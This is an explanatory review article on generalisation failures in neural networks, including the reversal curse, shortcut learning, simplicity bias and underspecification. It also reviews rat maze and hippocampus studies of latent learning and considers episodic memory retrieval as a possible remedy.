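# Why machine learning systems fail to generalise, and whether episodic memory can help

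## What generalisation means, and how networks and people store what they learn

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to deal correctly with cases that were not in its training data. Neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, generalise well in many ways and poorly in others. For example, suppose a language model (a network that produces text) has been trained on text that includes the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". If a user asks whom Plato taught, the model will usually answer "Aristotle", but if the user asks who taught Aristotle, it may get the answer wrong. The same model answers the second question correctly if the user pastes "Plato taught Aristotle" in front of it.

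The Plato and Aristotle example comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford. It is only an illustration, because the training text of any large model contains the two names in both orders many times. Experimenters who want to show the failure, which they call the reversal curse, therefore have to invent people and facts.

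This failure is odd because the model seems to have everything it needs. It must have stored the fact, since it can produce it in one direction, and it can reverse a relation when the sentence is part of the question. The problem therefore seems to be how the network stores the fact. That is why some researchers have turned to the study of human memory, where psychologists have long argued that there is more than one kind of store.

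### A new sample and a new kind of case

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines good generalisation roughly as the successful transfer of "representations, knowledge, and strategies from past experience to new experiences". For decades researchers tested for it in one way, by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible example has the same probability in both. The test cases are new only in the sense that they are further samples from the same source.

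Networks became very good at this. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. According to Hupkes and colleagues, other researchers kept finding over the same period that models with such scores failed when the test data differed from the training data in topic, sentence structure or length, or when the same problem was worded slightly differently. Test cases that differ from the training cases systematically, rather than by chance, are called out-of-distribution.

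For an input $x$ and its right answer $y$, $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $p(y|x)$ is the rule that links inputs to right answers. Hupkes and colleagues call it a covariate shift when $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ doesn't. In other cases the rule itself changes. The question about Aristotle's teacher is a covariate shift, because the right answer was always "Plato" and only the question is new.

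A question can be new even when its form is familiar. The model may have had plenty of practice answering "Who taught X?" about other people, but training never paired that question with this fact. Lampinen and colleagues describe such cases using the term latent learning, which comes from old experiments on rats in mazes. It means learning information that is irrelevant to the present task in a form that can serve a later one. A latent test is a question that was never asked in training but whose answer the training data imply. They claim that networks mostly fail such tests, even where the same networks pass ordinary tests on new samples.

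### Weights, gradient descent and context

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight. As Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, set it out, each unit adds up the activity $a_i$ of the units that feed it, multiplied by the weights $w_i$, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $f$:

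$$a = f\left(\sum_i w_i a_i\right)$$

Everything the network has learned is in the weights. At the start they are random. Training compares the network's output with a target, computes a number $L$ for how wrong the output was (the loss), and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This is gradient descent, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Learning stored in the weights is parametric learning, which some authors call in-weights learning.

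A language model's target is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss at each position is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. On the sentence about Plato, the last step of training makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but it does not directly make "Plato" more probable after "Aristotle's teacher was".

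After training, the weights stay fixed and a user supplies a prompt. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far make up its context, and the context window is the most text it can process at once. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a mechanism called attention computes how much each token in the context should influence the processing of every other token. Attention lets the model learn something new from the prompt and use it immediately without changing any weights, which is called in-context learning. According to the paper *Brain-AI convergence*, GPT-3's developers neither designed nor expected this ability, which emerged in the language model from next-word prediction alone.

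*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) gives a way to tell the two kinds of learning apart. For example, a learner might practise on short lists of French words with their English meanings, each ending in a query about one of the words. The learner then sees a list of German words with their meanings. If the query is "Katze", which is on the list, the learner can answer only by using the list. If the query is instead the French word "chat", the learner has to remember its meaning from practice, because the list doesn't include it.

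### Three places to hold information

Besides its weights and context, a system can hold information in an external store, which is a searchable collection of texts or recorded experiences outside the network. Retrieval means finding the stored items relevant to the current task and giving them to the model, usually by placing them in its context. In language models, the common name for this is retrieval-augmented generation, after work in 2020 in which Patrick Lewis and colleagues fetched Wikipedia articles and added them to the model's input.

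**Capacity.** Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings. These strings have no pattern to learn, so whatever a network retains of them is memorised. The amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on 15 trillion tokens, which gives it about one five-hundredth of a bit of capacity per token, so its weights cannot keep a record of all its training data. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorise particular passages until their capacity is full, then shift towards learning reusable patterns.

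The figure may be too low. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Over sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and they suggest that large models may hold substantially more than earlier estimates imply. The result does not convert neatly into bits per weight, however, because the table that gives each name its own vector also grows with the data. Either way, lack of room is a poor explanation for the Plato failure, because a model that can recall the fact in one direction evidently had space for it.

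The context is far smaller. GPT-3 could take in about two thousand tokens, and some recent models accept a million or more, which is still a tiny fraction of a training set. An external store does not have this limit. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2022 system that retrieved from trillions of tokens.

A network needs to see a fact many times to store it reliably in its weights. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models with 360 million weights on text that included invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They paraphrased each fact in many short documents and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Recall also depends on frequency in ordinary training text, where exposures aren't controlled.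 *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in OLMo, an openly documented language model, the logarithm of a fact's frequency has a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalls it.

Kumaran and colleagues give two reasons why this kind of learning has to be slow. Each experience is only one sample of the world, so small steps, averaged over many samples, give a better estimate of how things generally are. The best value for each weight also depends on all the others, so the signals for how to change it are weak and noisy early on. Learning a fact in one large step can damage what the network has already learned, because the same weights store all of it. This is called catastrophic interference. In their example, an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole should learn to avoid the place after one encounter, but a network that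 makes large changes to its weights to fit the lion may damage what it had learned about harmless animals.

A model can add information to its context by reading a prompt once, or to a store by saving it once. Information in the context is lost when the context ends, but saved information remains.

**Flexibility of use.** Facts stored in the weights tend to stay close to the form in which training presented them, as in the Plato example. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares models trained repeatedly on one sentence with models trained on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The first group did worse when they had to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason about what would follow if things were different, though they often came close. More varied training therefore made facts less tied to their original form.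 Facts also transfer poorly between languages. In a model that Gaber and colleagues trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language improved accuracy in the other only about 1 percent as much as seeing it in that other language would have.

Networks can usually put facts in the context to new uses more easily than facts stored in their weights, but they have to learn this ability in training. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found that networks without this training could not learn a simple sorting rule from a few examples. Networks that had practised on many such rules could, but they struggled when the categories followed no simple rule. When a network solves a task from its context, little of the experience lasts, because the network makes few errors and errors drive changes to the weights.

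A model cannot use an item in an external store until a search retrieves it. The retrieved item becomes part of the context, and the model can use it as flexibly as anything else there, provided the search found the right item.

### Episodic and semantic memory

Human learning shows a similar split between weights and context. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield ran their task on people as well as transformers, using pictures and digits in place of words. Participants could either memorise the digit that went with each picture or work out a rule from the display. When all pictures were equally common in training, people scored about 86 percent on tests that needed the rule and were at chance on tests that needed memory. When a few pictures dominated, they scored 97 percent on the memory tests and 17 percent on the rule tests. Transformers showed the same pattern. The study compared behaviour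 under different training, so it does not establish that brains and transformers use the same mechanisms.

Researchers compare the external store to human episodic memory. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term in a 1972 chapter. He defined episodic memory as memory for personal events and their relations in time and space, and semantic memory as organised knowledge of words, concepts, rules and the relations among them. For example, remembering a talk one gave in Budapest is episodic, while remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic. Tulving acknowledged that philosophers and people who studied memory disorders had expressed similar ideas before.

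Tulving later made his concept of episodic memory much more demanding. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) gave it three essential components: a self, a sense of subjective time, and the awareness of re-experiencing one's own past. He thought it was probably unique to humans. Researchers cannot test for this awareness in animals, and some use a criterion closer to his early one, memory for what happened, where and when.

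No AI memory system in this literature is meant to satisfy the demanding version, and many do not satisfy the modest one. A stored Wikipedia article does not record anything the system lived through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of a person who remembers that a colleague spoke at a workshop in Rome, without having been there. It classes this memory as semantic, even though it is about a particular past event. By that standard, most retrieved documents are closer to semantic memory. A store of the model's own training documents, or of an agent's recorded runs through a maze, is closer to episodic memory, since the system did at least process those items once. A document store also differs from human remembering, which is partly constructive, because it returns the same words every time.

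The part of the analogy that still holds is that the two systems store information differently. Kumaran and colleagues contrast parametric storage, where one set of weights serves a whole domain, with item-based storage, which keeps individual experiences separate. In their theory of complementary learning systems, different parts of the brain handle the two kinds of storage. For machines, episodic memory therefore means a store of individual experiences that the system can retrieve later, with no claim about what remembering feels like.

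### The proposal

Lampinen and colleagues propose that parametric learning captures what was useful for the training task, in a form that often does not carry over to a sufficiently different task. A system that also stores individual experiences, and can bring the relevant one back into context, could use its existing, more flexible in-context abilities to work out the answer. The question about Aristotle's teacher, for example, would become easy because the relevant sentence would be in context.

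*Latent learning* does not deny that networks can generalise out of distribution from their weights, and it says that associations in the data sometimes let a model reach the right answer without any store. It also does not present retrieval as the only remedy. Its experiments guarantee that the retrieved experiences include a relevant one, which no real search can do.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the proposal. Theoretical work on training can explain why we might expect the failure, and memory experiments on animals and people test whether episodic memory does this job in brains. Studies of trained models show how common the failures are. Fine-tuning experiments, which train an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, compare how well the model uses the same facts when they are in its weights and when they are in its prompt. Experiments with perfect retrieval measure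 the most a memory store could add. Tests of language models with actual retrieval, and of agents that remember past episodes, show how much of that benefit remains when the system has to find the right memory itself. Other methods write stored episodes back into the weights, and some remedies store no episodes at all, such as adding reversed versions of each fact to the training data.

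## What theory says about why trained networks fail on new kinds of input

Testing a network on data held back from training is the usual way to check it, and the mathematics behind this check has a condition attached. Suppose a training procedure chooses a classifier $f$ from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates, using $n$ examples that come independently from a distribution $P$. Let $\hat{R}(f)$ be the share of those examples that $f$ gets wrong, and $R_P(f)$ its error rate on fresh examples from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

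$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

So low training error means low error on new examples, provided there are many training examples relative to the number of candidate classifiers. Large networks have so many possible settings that this simple bound is too loose to be useful for them, which is one reason to hold data back for testing. Testing one finished classifier on held-out data is the case $|\mathcal{F}| = 1$. With 10,000 test examples, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

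All of this concerns fresh examples from $P$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a kind of contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. If the new examples come from another distribution $Q$, the most that holds in general is

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + d(P, Q)$$

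where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. If $Q$ consists entirely of questions that never occur under $P$, the distance is 1 and any error rate is possible. A latent test is a case of this kind, so a good score on held-out data offers no protection there.

### Why training can settle on the wrong rule

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. In the training data the background matches the animal 95 percent of the time, with cows on grass and camels on sand. In the test data it matches only 5 percent of the time, and nothing else about the photographs changes. A classifier that uses only the background is right 95 percent of the time on the training data and on held-out photographs from the same source, but only 5 percent of the time on the test data.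 The distance between the two distributions is 0.9, so the rise in error from 5 to 95 percent is the largest the inequality allows.

Training can favour such a classifier even when the network can also use the animal's shape. Suppose shape is the only other clue, the network reads it correctly 90 percent of the time in both sets, and the two clues go wrong independently. The best classifier weights each clue by its log-odds of being right, which are $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for the background and $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.20$ for the shape. It therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, so the best possible classifier for the training distribution behaves exactly like one that ignores shape. A classifier that used only shape would have scored 90 percent in both sets, but it would have scored lower than the background classifier on every test before deployment.

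D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the training task rewards the wrong rule. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, but they would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In the paper's example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort but fell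 to chance when the shapes changed places. The training pictures were consistent with what it had learned, because shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes. The outcome also depended on the network's design. The network was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

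With the stars and moons, unlike the cows and camels, a reliable rule fitted the training data perfectly, but the network learned another one. Part of the reason may be simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it. In one of their datasets, each image had a handwritten zero or one at the top and a photograph of a car or truck at the bottom. The digit and the vehicle always agreed, so either was enough to classify the image. The trained networks' accuracy fell to chance when the digits were shuffled between images, but barely changed when the vehicles were shuffled. In some of their synthetic datasets, the networks still relied on the simplest feature even though it could support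 at most about 95 percent accuracy and the more complex ones supported 100 percent.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition and proof for the same kind of network. The other evidence comes from datasets that researchers built to expose the effect, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. Other researchers also use simplicity bias to explain why networks generalise as well as they do on ordinary tests, since the bias helps when the simple rule is the right one.

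Simplicity bias does not always pick out one rule. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. Networks with equivalent held-out scores behaved quite differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They use this variation to distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the training task itself rewards one wrong rule, so networks trained in the same way should all show roughly the same defect.

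The failure on the question about Aristotle's teacher looks more like underspecification. A network could fit the training sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" perfectly whether it stored the fact in a form usable in both directions or in only one. Whether it can answer the question therefore depends on which form gradient descent finds.

### The reversal failure in a model with sixteen weights

A very small model is enough to show the answer in the simplest case. It has four entities, A, B, C and D, and predicts the next entity from the current one. The input $x$ is one-hot, which means a list of four numbers with a 1 for the current entity and 0 for the others. The weights form a table in which $W[j,i]$ is the score for entity $j$ coming next when the current entity is $i$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

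$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{W[j,i]}}{\sum_k e^{W[k,i]}}$$

All sixteen weights start at zero, so every entity has a probability of 0.25 after every other.

Now train the model on the sequence "A, B". The loss is $-\log P(B \mid A)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W[j,i]} = \big(P(j \mid A) - \mathbb{1}[j = B]\big)\, x_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=B]$ is 1 for B and 0 for the rest. The last factor, $x_i$, is 1 for A and 0 for the other three entities, so the gradient is zero everywhere except in the column for A. One step of size 1 raises $W[B,A]$ by $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and lowers the other three entries in that column by 0.25:

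| Score for next entity | Current: A | Current: B | Current: C | Current: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained direction has improved a lot:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx \frac{2.117}{4.453} \approx 0.475$$

A second step takes it to about 0.65, and further steps push it towards 1. $P(A \mid B)$ depends only on the column for B, which is still all zeros, so it stays at 0.25 however long training on "A, B" continues.

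Examples of reversal don't help this model. Adding both "C, D" and "D, C" to the training data changes only the columns for C and D. Adding "B, C" makes the result slightly worse, because training then pushes $P(A \mid B)$ below 0.25.

The table also shows the underspecification. Setting $W[A,B]$ to 10 would give the model the reversed fact, but the loss on "A, B" would be the same, so no gradient pushes the weight there and it stays where it started. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who named the reversal curse in *The Reversal Curse*, informally suggested a similar explanation. They called the gradient update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A, and not on having to predict A from B in the future.

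### From the weight table to transformers

A lookup table is much simpler than a language model, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that two richer models have the same problem. The first replaces one-hot inputs with fixed random vectors and scores each pair as $x^\top \Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. With one-hot vectors, this model is the table above. If the random vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on a withheld reversal stays high, even when the training data contain every other pair in both orders.

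The second is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, each made of an entity, a relation and another entity. As training goes on, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, but in the untrained direction it never rises above $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size, which is no better than a random guess. The same method also shows that learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not enable the model to go straight from A to C.

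Zhu, Huang and colleagues then trained a 24-layer transformer, which the proofs do not cover. They trained it on 140 pairs in both directions and another 60 in one direction only. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 reversals left out of training it did no better than a uniform guess.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) suggests that such models can fail even when they know what the relation words mean. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on invented family facts. For some people, the text stated the relation in only one form, such as "X is the father of Y". Under suitable training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of X?" correctly more than 95 percent of the time, though the text never described Y as anyone's son. That question uses the inverse relation, but it still runs from X to Y, as the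 training sentence did. When the question ran from Y to X, accuracy fell sharply. This is roughly what we would expect from the weight table, since training on X followed by Y strengthens the path from X to Y, and a new relation word can still use that path.

### How shared representations could soften the result

The proofs depend on simplifications that matter more than they appear to. In a real transformer, the path from an input token to an output score passes through at least two matrices, usually called value and output. Theorists, including Zhu, Huang and colleagues, often treat the product of these two as a single weight matrix. The two versions can represent the same functions, but gradient descent behaves differently on them.

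Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, showed this with a different kind of task. The training data give everyone's city but only some people's language, and the test asks for the missing languages. A one-layer transformer with two separate matrices learned to infer them, but the same transformer could not when the matrices were merged. When the matrices are separate, gradient descent favours solutions in which their product has a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. When people who live in the same city share a pattern, the model applies the language it learned for some of them to the rest.

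The same sharing also produces errors, because a bias towards shared patterns extends whatever regularity the data contain, whether or not it makes sense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts of this kind. When cities were paired with their true languages, the models ranked the right language first or very nearly first for people whose language was not stated in training. When the pairings were scrambled, such as Paris with Japanese, the models often learned the false rule too, though less reliably.

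Separate matrices alone do not enable a model to answer reversed questions, however. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer of this type, trained only on forward facts, gives the right answer to a reversed question the same score as the wrong candidates. They also proved that the right answer scores highest if the training data include statements linking each entity to itself, of the form "A is A", even though such statements carry no information about who is related to whom.

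A two-entity version of the weight table shows how it can happen. For simplicity, fix every weight that training pushes up at 1, and let $t$ be the untrained weight $W[A,B]$, which is the one that reversal needs. The table without and with the identity statements is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & t \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm of the first table is $1 + |t|$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, so the reversed fact is missing. For the second table, it is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ at $t = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 at $t = 1$, where the two columns are identical and one pattern describes the whole table. The preference for shared patterns therefore fills in the reversed weight even though no training example requires it.

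Ma and colleagues make the strong assumption that the vector for the reversed relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward one, as if earlier training had taught the model that "husband" and "wife" are opposites. In support, they cite word vectors that roughly show such regularities.

A fact and its reverse can also share parameters through the entities' vectors. Suppose each entity has one learned vector $u$, used both when the entity is the input and when it is the answer, and each relation $r$ has a matrix $M_r$. The score for B as the answer to "A, $r$" is $u_B^\top M_r u_A$. For the reversed relation $r'$, the score for A given B is $u_A^\top M_{r'} u_B$. If $M_{r'}$ is the transpose of $M_r$, the two scores are equal for every pair of entities. The model could learn this relationship between the matrices from pairs it sees in both directions. Storing a new fact by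 changing $u_A$ and $u_B$ would then raise the reversed score too. The weight table cannot do this because its entries for A-then-B and B-then-A are separate parameters.

Real transformers can exploit something similar, at least in favourable conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers on invented facts, giving each entity its own single learned vector. The models saw many facts in both directions and were then tested on the reversals of facts they had seen in only one direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When Wang and Sun instead gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared among several entities, accuracy on reversals fell to 0.0 percent.

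They offer two explanations. The first is that a transformer has to build its representation of a person from the tokens of the name, and this representation may differ between reading the name and being about to produce it. The second is that names overlap, so an update for one person disturbs what the model has stored about others. Results on other kinds of language model support these explanations. Models that learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text have a milder form of the failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to a stored weight that both directions share.

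### A formal sketch of latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues treat reversal as one case of a broader failure, and their formal sketch is meant to cover the other cases too. Let $x$ be a sequence of inputs, such as the sentences of a document. Let $t$ be a task cue, such as a question about the document, and let $f(x,t)$ be the right output. A language model trains on sequences of the form $[x, t, f(x,t)]$. For an agent in a maze, $x$ would be what it has seen and done so far, $t$ the object it has to reach, and $f(x,t)$ the best next move.

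Now take another task cue, $t'$, that would also have made sense with $x$. The model has practised $t'$ on other inputs, so it can do this kind of task. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on $[x, t, f(x,t)]$ will not in general teach the model $f(x,t')$ in a form that it can use later, when $x$ is no longer in its input. They expect this to hold even if the model could have predicted that $t'$ was a likely question. For example, an agent that walks past a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid gets no training signal for the route to the sphere, even if the sphere is a plausible goal.

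The Plato example gives four conditions, depending on the direction of the question and whether the original sentence is in the context. Here $x'$ denotes a context without that sentence.

| Condition | What the model receives | Right answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, with context: $[x, t]$ | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Forward, without context: $[x', t]$ | "Who did Plato teach?" | Aristotle | Succeeds |
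| Reversed, with context: $[x, t']$ | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | Succeeds |
| Reversed, without context: $[x', t']$ | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Plato | Mostly fails |

The first condition is the easiest, since the model can either read the answer or recall it. The second tests whether the fact is in the weights, and the third tests whether the model can reverse it. If the model passes both but fails the fourth, the failure is unlikely to come from a missing fact or a missing skill. This makes the comparison useful for the experiments with perfect retrieval described later.

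Putting $x$ back into the context turns the fourth condition into the third. The model no longer needs a strong connection from "Aristotle" to "Plato" in the weight table, because "Plato" is already in its input. It only has to find the name on the other side of "taught" and copy it. That procedure can be the same for every pair of names, so the model can learn it from other examples and apply it to a pair it has never had to reverse. The question was out-of-distribution for the weights, but with $x$ in the context it is a fairly ordinary new sample of a familiar reading task.

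This requires finding the sentence first. Searching an external store for "Aristotle" will find it whether the name comes first or last. Recalling the sentence from a model's own weights is harder, because the model has to get from "Aristotle" to a sentence that begins with "Plato", which is the direction it has not learned. This may be why strict reversals stayed difficult even for the models that Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained to reason at length before answering.

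Lampinen and colleagues offer the sketch, which is not a theorem, to give formal intuitions, and they say that ordinary text rarely separates neatly into inputs, task cues and outputs. They also list exceptions, such as when the answer for a given $x$ is the same whatever the task, so a model does not need to see every task to get it right. More generally, if the data contain associative cues, meaning co-occurrences that point to the answer, a model may succeed in the fourth condition without making the inference. The claim therefore applies to tasks that are "sufficiently different" from the trained one, but the sketch gives no measure of how different that is.

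### What the theory leaves open

The theorems show that failure is possible, and that it is certain under narrow assumptions. The reversal proofs by Zhu, Huang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues cover only models with at most one layer, in which every entity is a single token. The transformer proof by Zhu, Huang and colleagues also assumes that all the relevant weights start at zero, though in their result for the simpler model, training can start from pretrained weights if the model's predictions about the new facts start near chance.

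Positive results have the same limits. According to the theorem of Ma and colleagues, identity statements should make a model answer every reversed question correctly. But when they fine-tuned a real language model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples, it answered only about half correctly, compared with almost none before. The figure was close to 100 percent when one-token numbers replaced the names, and about 10 percent with three-token names. The identity statement "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" helped, but "The name of Alice is Alice" did not. The helpful statement also gives the model practice in producing "Alice" after a question about a wife, so it is a less pure test of the theorem.

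Similar experiments can give opposite results. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on single-token entities, with some pairs shown in both directions and others in only one, and found no generalisation to the missing reversals. Wang and Sun used a similar setup and found a great deal of it. They trained on thousands of entities for three million steps, whereas the earlier study used 140 two-way pairs, so the amount of training may explain the difference. None of these theorems gives the point at which a network would start to generalise.

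The theory also doesn't favour an external store over other remedies, since in these analyses different training data or a different way of representing entities can also remove the failure. Berglund and colleagues noted in their original paper that their explanation is compatible with a network learning from experience to store facts symmetrically, and proofs about one-layer models cannot rule that out for large models.

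## Memory experiments on animals and people

Hugh Blodgett published the classic experiment on latent learning in 1929. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. Two other groups found nothing there at first and ate later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell until Blodgett put food at the end, on the third day for one group and the seventh for the other. Within a day or two they did about as well as the rats that had found food all along, so they must have learned much of the maze without showing it.

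Edward Tolman made the result famous in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). Many psychologists then believed that rats learn a maze one turn at a time, by being rewarded for correct turns. If so, the unrewarded rats should have known almost nothing about the maze on the day food appeared. Tolman also described an experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt that comes even closer to a latent test. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran it for a week and visited both arms equally often. Spence and Lippitt then made some of them hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty rats went right. Lampinen and colleagues later built a simulated maze for artificial agents on the same principle.

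Tolman thought that a rat combines its walks into a cognitive map, a general picture of how places connect, and uses the map once it has a reason to. But a rat with an episodic memory of one particular walk past the food could behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers studied the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have great difficulty forming new memories of events.

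### Latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage

Kimble and Greene (1968), in *Absence of latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, compared rats with damage to the hippocampus, rats with damage to the neocortex (the brain's outer layer), and undamaged rats. Some rats in each group explored a maze beforehand, while others explored an open box. All then learned the maze for a water reward. Exploring the maze reduced later errors in the undamaged rats and in those with neocortical damage. It did not help the rats with hippocampal damage, even though they had explored more than normal rats.

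Means (1969), in *Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, thought the conditions of an earlier experiment had been unfavourable to rats with hippocampal damage. The rats had only 20 minutes to explore, and rats with this damage are poor at the maze used there anyway. They also tend to repeat whatever they did first, so their early wandering could have set up bad habits. Means used a T-shaped maze with a single choice and gave some of the rats 16 runs through it before they were hungry. Rats with hippocampal damage that had made these runs later needed an average of 3.3 free-choice trials to learn which side had food, compared with 5.8 for those that had not.

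That looks like latent learning, but on the first hungry run only 5 of the 11 rats with earlier experience (including controls with cortical damage) chose the correct side. Means concluded that the rats had mostly got used to the maze and had not learned where the food was. Getting used to a place is a much weaker form of learning than Spence and Lippitt reported.

A later paper by Kimble and other colleagues, *Further evidence for latent learning in hippocampal-lesioned rats* (1982), does report significant latent learning of a complex maze after substantial damage to the upper and outer parts of the hippocampus. The damaged rats were still worse than normal rats at the maze overall. Some of the hippocampus remained, so the surviving tissue may have contributed to the learning.

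Temporary inactivation gives a more precise test, because experimenters can switch a region off during one phase and leave it working in the others. *Dorsal hippocampus function in learning and expressing a spatial discrimination* describes an experiment by Gaskin and colleagues in which rats explored a maze while a drug silenced the dorsal (upper) hippocampus. These rats later learned to tell two neighbouring arms apart as well as other rats did. The same injections impaired the same animals on a different maze task, so the drug was working. But later experiments found that rats did need the dorsal hippocampus to retrieve what they had learned while exploring.

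This result is hard to explain if the hippocampus simply records the walk and plays it back, because the dorsal part could hardly have recorded a walk while it was silent. Either another region, perhaps the rest of the hippocampus, stored the information, or the dorsal hippocampus helps the rat use knowledge stored elsewhere.

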